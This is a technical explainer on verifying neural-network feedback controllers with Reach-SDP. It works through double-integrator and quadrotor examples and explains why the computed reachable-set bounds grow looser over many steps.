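The offsets $b_1, \dots, b_m$ that the solver finds at one step become the fixed vector $h$ in the description of the current set at the next. The facet directions become the rows of $H$, and the solver solves for new multipliers. The programs within a step are independent and can run in parallel, but the steps must run in order. With $m$ facets and $N$ steps, there are $mN$ semidefinite programs to solve.

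The first test of this recursion used a double integrator with a horizon of six steps. The experiments in the preprint and the conference version use the same plant but different networks, limits, initial sets and goals.

### The plant and the controller behind the network

A double integrator is a point moving along a line. Its state consists of a position $p$ and a velocity $v$, and the input $u$ is its acceleration. With one sample per second and a constant input between samples, the plant is

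$$\begin{bmatrix} p_{t+1} \\ v_{t+1} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} p_t \\ v_t \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} u_t, \qquad -1 \le u_t \le 1.$$

In each step the position changes by the average of the old and new velocities, which makes trajectories easy to check by hand.

In both versions the network imitates a model predictive controller that steers the state to the origin. At every step this controller plans ten inputs that minimize

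$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \left(p_k^2 + v_k^2 + u_k^2\right) + x_{10}^\top P\, x_{10}$$

while respecting the limits on state and input. The matrix $P$ comes from the Riccati equation, a standard equation of optimal control, and makes the last term equal to the cost of continuing forever without limits. The planned state $x_{10}$ must also lie in a terminal region, where the best controller without limits, the linear quadratic regulator, never violates any of them. When no limit matters, the predictive controller applies the regulator's law, which for these weights is approximately $u = -0.43p - 1.03v$.

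Hu and colleagues recorded 2,420 state-input pairs from this controller and trained ReLU networks on them. They do not report how closely the networks fitted the data.

| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 10 and 5 neurons | four layers of 10 neurons |
| Position limits | $[-5, 5]$ | $[-5, 5]$ |
| Velocity limits | $[-1, 1]$ | $[-5, 5]$ |
| Initial set | $[2.5, 3] \times [-0.25, 0.25]$ | $[3, 4] \times [0.5, 1.5]$ |
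| Goal after six steps | $[-0.25, 0.25]^2$ | $[-0.5, 0.5]^2$ |
| Facet directions | eight | not stated |
| Matrix in each program | $20 \times 20$ | $45 \times 45$ |
| Coupling multipliers | 136 | 861 |

The last two rows follow from the network sizes, including the two neurons that clip the input.

### The preprint: a velocity limit with no slack

The eight facet directions in the preprint give upper and lower bounds on $p$, $v$, $p - v$ and $p + v$. Each set is therefore an octagon, and six steps take 48 programs. Because the bounds on $p$ and $v$ are parallel to the sides of the limits and the goal, the reach-avoid check only compares numbers:

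- At $t = 0$, the initial set lies inside the limits.
- At $t = 1$ to $5$, the bounds on $p$ must lie within $\pm 5$ and those on $v$ within $\pm 1$.
- At $t = 6$, all four bounds must lie within $\pm 0.25$, which also satisfies the limits.

The position limit is easy to meet, since the point starts near 3 and moves toward zero. The velocity limit is harder because clipping restricts the acceleration but not the velocity, so the loop stays within the limit only if the network has learned to do so. From the start $(3, -0.25)$, the regulator's law gives an input of about $-1.05$, which is clipped to $-1$. The velocity then becomes $-1.25$, which exceeds the limit of $-1$ in magnitude. The predictive controller accounts for the limit and applies $-0.75$, which brings the velocity to exactly $-1$.

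A perfect copy of the predictive controller would therefore touch the limit after one step, and any excess in the computed set would make the check fail. Hu and colleagues report that every check passed, so either their network stays slightly inside the limit or the program's bound is exact there. They don't publish the offsets that would show which is true.

The goal leaves a larger margin. No controller within the limits can reach it in fewer than four steps from $(3, 0.25)$, the corner that is farthest away and moving outward. The predictive controller brings the state from this corner to about $(0.01, -0.04)$ in six steps, which leaves a margin of at least 0.2 on every side for the network's imitation error and the program's conservatism.

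### The conference version: a corner on the position limit

The conference version relaxes the velocity limit and starts farther out, with the point moving away from the goal. The hardest start is the corner $(4, 1.5)$. The stated weights and limits determine what the predictive controller does from there:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.34 |
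| Velocity | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.70 | −1.00 | −0.43 |
| Input | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.56 | |

At steps 1 and 2 the position is exactly 5, which is the limit and is allowed, but only full braking in both of the first two steps keeps the point from crossing it. The network learned from examples in which the input was exactly $-1$, so its raw output near this corner could be slightly above or below $-1$. Clipping would change an output of $-1.04$ to $-1$, but it would leave $-0.96$ unchanged, and the next position would then be 5.02.

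The check passes only if the network brakes fully at this corner and the program proves a position bound of exactly 5 at two consecutive steps. Hu and colleagues report that the verification succeeded and plot the sets against the line $p = 5$. But 5 and 5.001 look the same on a plot, and a numerical solver satisfies its constraints only up to a small tolerance, so confirming the result would require the offsets themselves.

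The last check is tight as well. If a trajectory from this corner has slowed to the goal's velocity range after five steps, its position is still 1.5 or more, so six steps is the shortest possible horizon. The predictive controller arrives with a velocity of $-0.43$, only 0.07 above the goal's lower limit. If the network follows the controller closely, the computed lower bound on velocity can be off by no more than about 0.07 for the check to pass.

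### What the comparison with exact sets leaves out

In both versions, Hu and colleagues draw the exact reachable sets in blue and the computed ones in red, and describe the result as tight. They give no area ratios, distances between boundaries or runtimes. They do not explain how they computed the exact sets or run any other method for comparison. In the preprint, they call the polytopes minimum-volume, but they drop the word in the conference version. The polytopes can have minimum volume only among octagons with the chosen directions, and only if the program's bounds are exact.

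The exact reachable sets can be computed for a loop this small. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, pass the current set through the network one neuron at a time. If a neuron's input changes sign within the set, they cut the set along the line where the input is zero, leave the positive part unchanged and set the neuron's output to zero on the negative part. They then apply the plant equation to each piece, keeping each state paired with its control input. The result is a union of convex pieces, whose number grows exponentially with the number of layers and neurons in the worst case.

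*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) compares Reach-SDP with exact sets on a double integrator. After two steps, the Reach-SDP set was about 79 percent too large. This figure depends on the network, the initial set and the facet directions, so it does not measure how loose the 2020 sets were. But it shows that Reach-SDP can be quite loose after two steps, even on a plant this simple. Everett, Habibi and How reran the 2020 plant with their own network in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), and did report runtimes and errors.

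### Why eight directions work in the plane

The preprint gives no reason for its eight directions, but the plant's dynamics are a possible reason. If the controller applied the same input everywhere, initial states with higher velocity would move farther, so one step would turn the initial square into a parallelogram leaning to the right. Its sides are perpendicular to $(0, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, both among the eight directions, so the octagon fits it exactly. The smallest enclosing rectangle with sides parallel to the axes would have twice the area.

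The other diagonal is useful when the input depends on the state. If the controller brakes harder at larger positions, the states with the largest $p$ end up with the lowest velocities, and the set leans to the left. The bounds on $p + v$ then cut off the empty corners.

Even for a constant input, the best directions change from step to step. After a second step, the slanted sides of the parallelogram are perpendicular to $(1, -2)$, which is not among the eight directions. The octagon now has twice the area of the exact set, even though the program computes every offset exactly. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) calls this shape mismatch error and distinguishes it from the propagation error that comes from relaxing the network.

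For a linear map $x^+ = Ax$ with an invertible $A$, the simple remedy is to replace each facet direction $a^\top$ with $a^\top A^{-1}$ at every step. This turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, -1)$ and then into $(1, -2)$. A ReLU loop, however, applies a different affine map for each pattern of active neurons, and each map requires its own directions.

In the plane, an engineer can avoid the problem by spacing the facet directions evenly. With eight of them, every direction is within 22.5 degrees of one of them. A regular octagon circumscribed around a disc has about 5 percent more area than the disc, while a circumscribed square has 27 percent more.

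### Why the same approach fails in higher dimensions

The quadrotor in Hu and colleagues' other experiment has six state variables. In six dimensions, the smallest cube around a ball has more than twelve times the ball's volume. A polytope would need at least 679 facet directions to have one within 22.5 degrees of every direction, because each covers about 0.15 percent of the sphere.

Each extra facet adds a program to every step and enlarges the programs of the following step, which need one multiplier for each pair of facets. An octagon needs 28 multipliers, while a polytope with 679 facets needs 230,181. Everett and colleagues found that more facets in Reach-LP, which has no such multipliers, gave smaller sets and increased the runtime in proportion to their number. Reach-SDP's runtime must grow faster than that.

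An engineer therefore has to use fewer directions and choose them well. Boxes need only two facets per dimension, but Entesari and Fazlyab warn that they can become too conservative. One alternative is to simulate some trajectories and use principal component analysis to align the box with the directions in which the samples spread most. *Automatic Dynamic Parallelotope Bundles for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) reports that directions chosen this way, or from a linear approximation of the dynamics, improved accuracy by an order of magnitude over fixed or random ones.

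Entesari and Fazlyab instead derive the directions from the network, so the engineer doesn't have to choose them by hand as in Reach-SDP. Their method propagates the directions through each layer with a generalized inverse of its weight matrix, much like the rule for $A^{-1}$, and adjusts them to the shape of the activation function. The method is heuristic because the usual ways of finding the exact facets after a dimension-reducing layer have doubly exponential complexity.

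### What the certificate covers

The network's weights are constants in every program, so a passed check holds only for those weights. Retraining the network on the same 2,420 samples from different random initial weights produces a different controller, which needs a new proof. The predictive controller does not appear in the programs, so the certificate does not rely on that controller's guarantees or show that the network imitates it well. A network that steered quite differently could pass the same checks.

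The certificate also applies only to the sampled model. In the conference experiment, the corner trajectory under full braking is at position 5 after one second and again after two, so it satisfies the limit at both samples. But it starts the second interval still moving outward at 0.5 and reaches 5.125 half a second later before turning back.

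## The quadrotor: ellipsoids and plants made linear

The second test in the 2020 paper has three times as many states as the double integrator. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, flies toward the origin, and its state lists three positions and three velocities. Its inputs are the pitch angle $\theta$, the roll angle $\varphi$ and the thrust $\tau$. The velocities change according to

$$\dot v_x = g\tan\theta, \qquad \dot v_y = -g\tan\varphi, \qquad \dot v_z = \tau - g,$$

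where $g = 9.81$ m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. Both angles must stay within 20 degrees of level, and the thrust between 0 and $2g$. Each position has to remain between $-5$ and 5 m, and each velocity between $-1$ and 1 m/s.

### Ten steps toward a goal box

As before, the network imitates a model predictive controller, but this one plans with the nonlinear equations. The controller looks 30 steps of 0.1 s ahead, and each plan must end at rest at the origin. Hu and colleagues collected 4,531 state-input pairs for which the planning problem had a solution and used them to train a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

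The initial set is an ellipsoid centered at position $(4.7, 4.7, 3)$ and velocity $(0.95, 0, 0)$. It extends 0.05 m from the center in each position and 0.01 m/s in each velocity. The drone therefore starts about 0.3 m from the limit $p_x \le 5$ and moves toward it at nearly 1 m/s. After ten steps, or one second, its position must lie in the goal box

$$[3.7, 4.1] \times [2.5, 3.5] \times [1.2, 2.6].$$

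Hu and colleagues report that the computed ellipsoids verify this property. They plot the ellipsoids next to the exact sets but give no volumes or solve times.

The position limit leaves some room to brake. A drone that starts at $p_x = 4.75$ with an outward velocity of 0.95 m/s has to decelerate at 1.8 m/s² to stop before 5. A tilt of 20 degrees provides 3.57 m/s², about twice as much.

The published velocity limits are inconsistent with the start and goal sets. Every permitted start has $p_y \ge 4.65$. A drone that respects the 1 m/s limit can move at most 1 m in one second, so it still has $p_y \ge 3.65$ at the end, while the goal requires $p_y \le 3.5$. No controller can satisfy both requirements, so no valid over-approximation can pass both checks. The predictive controller has the same problem, since a drone 4.7 m from the origin cannot reach it within three seconds at 1 m/s.

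A looser velocity limit than the printed one would explain both discrepancies. A drone that starts at the center of the initial set and tilts fully for the whole second reaches about $p_x = 3.87$ and $p_y = 2.92$, inside the goal's ranges, with speeds of 2.6 and 3.6 m/s along those axes. The plots show only positions and the line $p_x = 5$. The experiment therefore supports the claims about the goal and the position limit, but it cannot have certified the velocity limits as printed.

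### One ellipsoid per step

Hu and colleagues use ellipsoids here because good facet directions are hard to find in six dimensions. The choice mostly affects how many semidefinite programs must be solved. Ellipsoids need one per step, or ten in total, while even a plain box would need twelve per step, or 120 in total.

The size of each program depends mainly on the network. The stacked vector has entries for 6 states, 64 hidden neurons, 6 clipping neurons and a constant 1, so the matrix condition is $77 \times 77$, and the Schur complement step enlarges it to $83 \times 83$. Each program has 2,415 multipliers that couple pairs of neurons and 210 multipliers for single neurons. The next ellipsoid adds 27 unknowns, 21 in the symmetric matrix $D$ and 6 in the vector $d$.

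Checking an ellipsoid against a box is easy. In coordinate $i$, the ellipsoid $\|Dx + d\|_2 \le 1$ with center $q$ covers exactly the range

$$q_i \pm \|D^{-1}e_i\|_2,$$

where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The goal check compares three such ranges with the sides of the goal box.

How tightly an ellipsoid fits the true reachable set depends on that set's shape. If no neuron changes sign anywhere in the current ellipsoid, the loop applies a single affine map to it, and the image is another ellipsoid (a flat one if the map is singular), so an ellipsoid can fit it exactly. This is more likely for a small initial set like the one in this experiment. The fit is worst for sets with corners. The smallest ellipsoid around a six-dimensional cube has about 17 times its volume and is $\sqrt6$, or about 2.4, times as wide in every coordinate. A cube that extends 0.05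 m from its center would appear to extend 0.12 m.

Minimizing volume also has little to do with the engineer's question. The goal restricts only positions, but the volume depends on all six coordinates, so the optimizer may accept a wider range of $p_x$ in exchange for a narrower range of $v_z$. A simple remedy, which Hu and colleagues do not mention, is to keep the ellipsoid from step 9 as the current set and solve six half-space programs for the faces of the goal box. This is possible because the input and output shapes in the matrix condition are independent. The resulting bounds are never looser than the range of the final ellipsoid, because if an ellipsoid satisfies the matrix condition, the S-procedure uses the same multipliers, suitably scaled, to prove the bound for every half-space that contains it. The same approach works for $p_x \le 5$ at every step.

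### Absorbing the tangent into the input

The quadrotor's equations are not linear in the angles, because they contain $\tan\theta$ and $\tan\varphi$. Hu and colleagues remove these by defining the input as

$$u = (\tan\theta,\; \tan\varphi,\; \tau).$$

The equations are linear in this input. The tangent is strictly increasing between $-20$ and $20$ degrees, so each permitted angle corresponds to exactly one value of the new input, and the limits on the angle become $-0.364 \le u_1 \le 0.364$. The network is trained to output the tangents, and the drone recovers the angles by applying the arctangent, as Hu and colleagues note in the conference version. Replacing the angles with their tangents is a change of variables, so it introduces no approximation error.

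Redefining the inputs makes the plant linear because each nonlinear term involves only one input and no states. If the network output the angles, the tangent would sit between the network and the plant and would need its own quadratic constraint. Such a constraint exists because the tangent's slope lies between 1 and 1.13 on this range. Air resistance cannot be absorbed into the inputs this way because it depends on velocity, which is a state.

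The change of variables is exact for the model, but the model simplifies the physics. Rotors push along the drone's own axis, so if the drone pitches by $\theta$ without rolling, a thrust with vertical part $\tau$ has a horizontal part of $\tau\tan\theta$. The model uses $g\tan\theta$, which is correct only when $\tau = g$ and the vertical velocity is therefore constant. An engineer could define $w = \tau\tan\theta$ as a new input, but its limits, $|w| \le 0.364\,\tau$, would depend on the thrust. The permitted inputs would then no longer form a box, and Hu and colleagues leave such input limits to future work.

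### From continuous time to steps of 0.1 seconds

The quadrotor's equations describe continuous motion, while Reach-SDP needs a rule that takes the state from one sample to the next. Write the equations as $\dot x = A_c x + w$, where $w = B_c u + c_c$ collects the input and gravity and stays constant during a step of length $h$. The matrix $A_c$ only copies velocities into the rates of change of positions. Applying it twice gives zero, so $A_c^2 = 0$ and the series for the exact solution stops early:

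$$x^+ = (I + hA_c)\,x + \left(hI + \tfrac{h^2}{2}A_c\right) w.$$

Along each axis, the update is $p^+ = p + hv + \tfrac{h^2}{2}a$ and $v^+ = v + ha$, where $a$ is the acceleration. With $h = 1$, this is the double integrator from the previous experiment. The quadrotor plant consists of three double integrators that interact only through the network.

The fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, a standard way to integrate differential equations, reproduces this rule exactly. It evaluates the right-hand side four times during a step. Because $A_c^2 = 0$, the four values are

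$$k_1 = A_c x + w, \qquad k_2 = k_3 = A_c x + w + \tfrac{h}{2}A_c w, \qquad k_4 = A_c x + w + hA_c w.$$

The method averages the four slopes with weights $\tfrac16, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac16$, which gives $A_c x + w + \tfrac{h}{2}A_c w$. Multiplying this average by $h$ and adding $x$ yields the exact rule.

Euler's method uses only $k_1$, so it drops the term $\tfrac{h^2}{2}A_c w$. At a tilt of 20 degrees, this term is $0.005 \times 3.57$, or about 0.018 m of horizontal position per step. Vertically, where the acceleration can be as large as $g$ in either direction, the term can reach 0.049 m per step, almost the initial radius of 0.05 m.

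These errors add up as long as the acceleration keeps its sign. For the same sequence of inputs, the velocities from both methods agree, and after $N$ steps the positions differ by

$$\tfrac{h^2}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} a_t = \tfrac{h}{2}\,(v_N - v_0).$$

A drone that tilts fully for one second changes its horizontal velocity by 3.57 m/s, so the Euler position is off by 0.18 m, almost half the goal box's 0.4 m width in $p_x$.

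In the conference version, Hu and colleagues say they discretized the linear model with the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method. In the preprint, they mention this method only for the predictive controller's nonlinear model and don't specify how they discretized the plant for the reachability analysis. Everett and colleagues used Euler's method for the same quadrotor in their Reach-LP experiments. Their sets enclose the Euler model's states, which after a few steps can differ from the continuous model's states by more than the initial radius.

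An exact rule still covers only the states at the samples, but for this plant the states between them are easy to bound. Between two samples the velocity changes linearly, and the position follows a parabola that departs from the straight line between its endpoints by at most $|a|h^2/8$, which is 0.0045 m horizontally and 0.012 m vertically. The engineer can extend the certificate for $p_x \le 5$ to all times by checking $p_x \le 4.9955$ at the samples. For an obstacle in the middle of the room, the engineer must check the convex hull of each pair of consecutive sets, widened by the same amounts. For the double integrator's one-second steps, the same formula gives the overshoot of 0.125 found earlier.

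### Plants that leave a remainder

Many plants have nonlinearities that no change of input removes. Hu and colleagues leave these to future work, but their matrix condition needs only one more term to cover them. The engineer first linearizes the plant around a chosen state and input and keeps the error as a separate vector $r$, the remainder:

$$x^+ = Ax + Bu + c + r(x, u).$$

The next task is to find numbers $\rho_i$ with $|r_i| \le \rho_i$ for every state in the current set and every permitted input. Taylor's theorem provides them from bounds on the second derivatives. If the remainder is not centered on zero, the engineer can move its midpoint into $c$. Since the loop clips the input, the range of $u$ is known in advance, so this calculation does not require analyzing the network.

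The remainder then joins the stacked vector, which becomes $(\xi, r)$. Its bounds are quadratic inequalities, $\rho_i^2 - r_i^2 \ge 0$, with multipliers $\sigma_i \ge 0$. Let $E_{\text{rem}}$ be the matrix that picks out $(r, 1)$. The new term is

$$M_{\text{rem}} = E_{\text{rem}}^\top \begin{bmatrix} -\mathrm{diag}(\sigma) & 0 \\ 0 & \sum_i \sigma_i\rho_i^2 \end{bmatrix} E_{\text{rem}},$$

and the output matrix gains an identity block because $r$ adds directly to the next state:

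$$E_{\text{out}} = \begin{bmatrix} A & 0 & \cdots & 0 & -B & I & B\bar u + c \\ 0 & 0 & \cdots & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrices for the current set and the network gain columns of zeros. The enlarged condition is

$$M_{\text{in}} + M_{\text{mid}} + M_{\text{rem}} + M_{\text{out}} \preceq 0.$$

The proof is the same as before, with one more nonnegative term in the sum.

Leaving out the linearization remainder invalidates this proof. For example, suppose the plant is $x^+ = 0.5x + 0.1x^2$, with no control input and $x \in [-1, 1]$. Linearizing at zero gives $x^+ \approx 0.5x$ and the set $[-0.5, 0.5]$, but the state $x = 1$ moves to 0.6, outside that set. If the goal were $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the check would pass even though some trajectories miss the goal. Conservatism can't cause such a false proof, only false alarms. Later sets would also be unreliable because they would be computed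 from a set that lacks some of the actual states. With the remainder, which lies between 0 and 0.1, the program returns $[-0.5, 0.6]$, which contains the exact set $[-0.4, 0.6]$.

The size of the remainder depends on how far the states and inputs can be from the point of linearization. Halving all these distances reduces the Taylor bound to a quarter. Since $A$, $B$ and $c$ may change from step to step, the engineer can linearize again around the center of each new set. This helps with the states, but the range of inputs stays wide unless the engineer also bounds the network's output on the current set.

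For polytopes, the extra inequalities add no looseness of their own. Let $\alpha_i$ be entry $i$ of a facet direction. The remainder contributes

$$\min_{\sigma_i > 0}\; \max_{r_i} \left[\alpha_i r_i + \sigma_i(\rho_i^2 - r_i^2)\right] = \min_{\sigma_i > 0} \left[\frac{\alpha_i^2}{4\sigma_i} + \sigma_i\rho_i^2\right] = |\alpha_i|\,\rho_i$$

to the facet's offset, which is the largest value that $\alpha_i r_i$ can take. An engineer can therefore solve the original program and add $\sum_i |\alpha_i|\rho_i$ to each offset afterward. An ellipsoid has no separate offsets to adjust, so it requires the enlarged condition.

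### Disturbances and sensor noise

A gust of wind enters the equations in the same place as the remainder. The matrix condition above covers it if its effect on each state has a known bound, even if that effect changes at every step. The Euler error can be treated the same way, with bounds of 0.018 m horizontally and 0.049 m vertically, although the exact rule makes this unnecessary for the quadrotor.

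Sensor noise enters earlier, because the network receives $x + \nu$ instead of $x$. The noise $\nu$ becomes another part of the stacked vector, and the inputs to the first layer become $W^0(x + \nu) + b^0$. The engineer cannot simply add a correction to the offsets at the end, because the noise passes through the neurons.

For the quadrotor, Everett and colleagues included both kinds of noise in Reach-LP: sensor errors of up to 0.001 and process noise of up to 0.005 in each coordinate. They used axis-aligned boxes for the reachable sets, and computing twelve steps took 4.89 seconds. The process noise is too small to also cover the Euler error. They point out that Reach-SDP, unlike their method, does not guarantee a bound on worst-case noise. This is correct for the 2020 program, which treats the outside influence $c$ as a known vector, but it is not a limitation of quadratic constraints.

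### Keeping polynomials and products

A remainder box ignores the connection between the remainder and the state. In the example above, the program combined the lowest linear part, $-0.5$, with a remainder of 0, although the remainder at $x = -1$ is actually 0.1. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid this loss for plants with a polynomial term $\bar f(x)$:

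$$x^+ = Ax + \bar f(x) + Bu + c + \omega,$$

where $\omega$ is bounded noise. As in Reach-LP, they first replace the network by linear upper and lower bounds. The offset for a facet direction $a$ is then

$$\max_{x}\; m^\top x + a^\top \bar f(x) + n,$$

where $x$ ranges over the current set, and $m$ and $n$ come from the plant, the noise limits and the linear bounds on the network. The polynomial stays in the objective, so the maximization uses the same $x$ in both terms. For $x^+ = 0.5x + 0.1x^2$ this gives the exact set $[-0.4, 0.6]$.

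However, the problem is no longer a linear program. A polynomial can have several local maxima, and a solver that stops at one below the global maximum would return an offset that is too small. A guarantee therefore requires an upper bound on the global maximum. The polynomial in this formulation also contains only states, so it does not cover plants that multiply a state by an input.

Such products occur in bilinear plants,

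$$x^+ = Ax + Bu + c + \sum_j u_j N_j x,$$

where each matrix $N_j$ describes how input $j$ changes the effect of the state. Quadratic constraints suit these plants well. Both $x$ and $u$ are affine functions of the stacked vector $\xi$, so their products are quadratic in $\xi$, and the matrix condition accepts any quadratic expression. For a facet direction $a$, the engineer only has to add the products $a^\top N_j x\,u_j$ to $M_{\text{out}}$. The condition remains linear in the offset and the multipliers, and the plant needs no linearization.

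A small invented loop shows how much this can help. Let

$$x^+ = x - \tfrac12 xu, \qquad u = \max(0, x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

The largest possible next state is $\tfrac12$, reached from $x = 1$. Write $y$ for the neuron's output, so that $u = y$. The program can use $xy - y^2 = 0$ with multiplier $\tfrac12$ and $y - x \ge 0$ with multiplier 1:

$$\left(x - \tfrac12 xy - b\right) + \tfrac12\left(xy - y^2\right) + (y - x) = -\tfrac12(y - 1)^2 + \tfrac12 - b.$$

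This is nonpositive for $b = \tfrac12$, so the bound is exact. Linearizing around $x = 0$ and $u = 0$ would give $x^+ \approx x$ with a remainder between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ for inputs from 0 to 1, and so a bound of 1.5. Linearizing around $u = \tfrac12$ lowers the bound to 1, which is still twice the true value.

The more realistic quadrotor model also fits this form, because the horizontal acceleration $\tau\tan\theta$ is a product of two entries of $u$. The angles and the thrust keep their separate limits, so the permitted inputs remain a box. This works directly only for half-spaces. The condition for an ellipsoid squares the next state, which turns products into terms of degree four that the matrix condition cannot represent. Fitting an ellipsoid therefore requires adding each product to the stacked vector as a new variable $s$, with the equation $s = u_j x_k$. This is a quadratic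 equation, so its multiplier can have either sign, like the one for $y^2 = vy$. Higher powers can be handled in the same way, for example by writing $x^3$ as $x$ times a variable that equals $x^2$. However, each new variable enlarges the matrix and adds another relation that the S-procedure may capture only loosely.

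## Why the bounds loosen over many steps

Reach-SDP computes each reachable set from the one before, so any overestimate in one step carries into the next. Some of the overestimate comes from replacing the neurons with inequalities (relaxation loss). The rest comes from enclosing each step's states in a simple shape that does not fit them exactly (the wrapping effect). Either loss can compound over many steps, even if it is small in a single step.

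### Relaxation loss in the two-neuron loop

The loop with two identical neurons, $x^+ = 0.25x + \max(0,x) - \max(0,x)$, isolates relaxation loss. Its state is a single number, so every reachable set is an interval and the shape always fits. Without coupling multipliers, the program turns $[-1, 1]$ into $[-0.5, 0.5]$, while the exact next set is $[-0.25, 0.25]$. The ReLU constraints stay valid when the state and all the outputs grow or shrink by the same positive factor, so the same thing happens at every later step. The computed interval halves each time, and the exact one shrinks to a quarter:

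| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed half-width | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Exact half-width | 1 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Ratio | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

After $N$ steps, the computed interval is $2^N$ times as wide as the true one. Every trajectory comes within 0.01 of zero in four steps, but the computed interval takes seven steps to shrink enough to prove that the state is that close.

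Relaxation loss does not always compound. In the other invented loop, $x^+ = \max(0,x) - 0.75x$ with $x \in [-1, 3]$, the program returns $[0, 0.875]$ after one step, while the exact set is $[0, 0.75]$. After that the state is never negative, so the neuron is always on and the relaxation adds no further loss. Each later step shrinks both intervals to a quarter of their width, so the computed one stays 17 percent too wide. New relaxation loss arises only when some neuron's input changes sign within the computed set. A larger set makes this more likely, so excess size from any source can loosen the next relaxation.

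### The wrapping effect

The bounds can also loosen when the program has nothing to relax. An example is a plant with no neurons that rotates the plane by 45 degrees at each step, for which the program computes every facet offset exactly. If the initial set is an upright square and the facet directions are those of an upright box, the square stands on its corner after one step, and the smallest such box around it has twice its area. The next step rotates this whole box, including the four corner regions that no trajectory can reach, so the area doubles again. After eight steps the exact set is back where it started, but the computed box has 256 times its area.

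Four more facet directions, along the diagonals, remove the problem when each step turns the set by 45 degrees. That turn maps the eight directions onto each other, so the octagon fits the square at every step. With a turn of 30 degrees, a regular octagon grows by 15 percent in area per step and a box by 87 percent. After ten steps, the octagon's area has grown about fourfold and the box's about 500-fold.

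The double integrator from the 2020 experiments has the same problem. Suppose the network reproduces the regulator's law near the origin and none of its neurons changes sign. The loop is then linear:

$$\begin{bmatrix} p^+ \\ v^+ \end{bmatrix} \approx \begin{bmatrix} 0.78 & 0.49 \\ -0.43 & -0.03 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} p \\ v \end{bmatrix}.$$

Starting from the square $[-0.25, 0.25]^2$, the largest possible position develops as follows, depending on the shape that encloses the states at each step:

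| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.028 | 0.0017 |
| Octagon with the preprint's eight directions | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| Upright box | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Every trajectory converges to the origin, but the box never shrinks to it. The box's half-widths $\hat p$ and $\hat v$ follow the same equations with all minus signs removed, because a box allows every position together with every velocity. Under these equations $\hat p + \hat v/2$ stays constant, so the box cannot shrink to a point. The octagon keeps some of the relation between position and velocity and shrinks by almost half per step. After six steps, the octagon would pass the check for the preprint's goal, $[-0.25, 0.25]^2$, and the box would fail it.

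This loss does not occur with ellipsoids in a linear loop, and it is smaller with polytopes if the facet directions adapt at each step, as in the method of Entesari and Fazlyab.

### When a contracting loop hides the losses

Let $\rho$ be the factor by which the exact set's width changes in one step, and $\kappa$ the factor by which the program overestimates the width in that step. The computed width is then multiplied by $\rho\kappa$ at each step. If this product is below 1, the computed sets shrink and a plot of them shows no obvious problem, even though the ratio of their width to the exact width grows like $\kappa^N$ over $N$ steps. In the two-neuron loop, $\rho = 0.25$ and $\kappa = 2$, so the computed width halves at each step.

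Tripling the weights of the two neurons leaves the loop's behavior unchanged because the neurons still cancel, but without coupling multipliers the computed bound on the input is now 1.5. The computed interval grows by half at each step. After five steps it extends to 7.6 in both directions, while the exact interval extends to 0.001. From the computed sets alone, an engineer would conclude that the loop might be unstable.

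A strongly contracting loop is therefore an easy test. Under the regulator's law, each step of the double integrator reduces the area of any set to about 19 percent of its previous value. The program could overestimate the area fivefold at every step and the computed sets would still shrink. But when clipping holds the input at the same limit throughout the set, as it probably does at the start of the conference experiment, the plant preserves area and any overestimate remains visible.

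The hybrid-zonotope comparison mentioned earlier gives an idea of the combined losses on a double integrator. The Reach-SDP set there was 79 percent too large after two steps, or about 34 percent per step, compounded. At a constant rate, the set would be 5.7 times the size of the exact set after six steps. The real rate varies with the neurons that change sign. Everett and colleagues measured the error at each step in 2021.

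### Bounds on each neuron's input

One remedy is to give the program more facts about the neurons. Hu and colleagues proposed local bounds for this purpose. If a neuron's input $v$ lies between $\ell < 0$ and $\bar v > 0$, its output lies on or below the straight line that joins the ends of the ReLU's graph:

$$y \le \frac{\bar v\,(v - \ell)}{\bar v - \ell}.$$

In the one-neuron loop, $\ell = -1$ and $\bar v = 3$, so $y \le 0.75(x+1)$. Subtracting $0.75x$ gives the exact bound, $x^+ \le 0.75$, instead of $x^+ \le 0.875$. In the two-neuron loop, the line is redundant because the program already confines each neuron to the triangle below it.

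Local bounds also make the program smaller. A neuron whose input is never positive outputs zero, and one whose input is never negative outputs its input unchanged. Both kinds of neuron can be dropped from the program without loosening the relaxation.

The simplest way to find local bounds is interval arithmetic, which combines the worst cases from one layer to the next without accounting for relations between neurons. If a second-layer neuron received $y_1 - y_2$ from the two identical neurons, interval arithmetic would give the range $[-1, 1]$, although the value is always zero. A linear program that keeps each output within its triangle and uses the same $x$ for both gives $[-0.5, 0.5]$, and the coupling inequality gives exactly zero.

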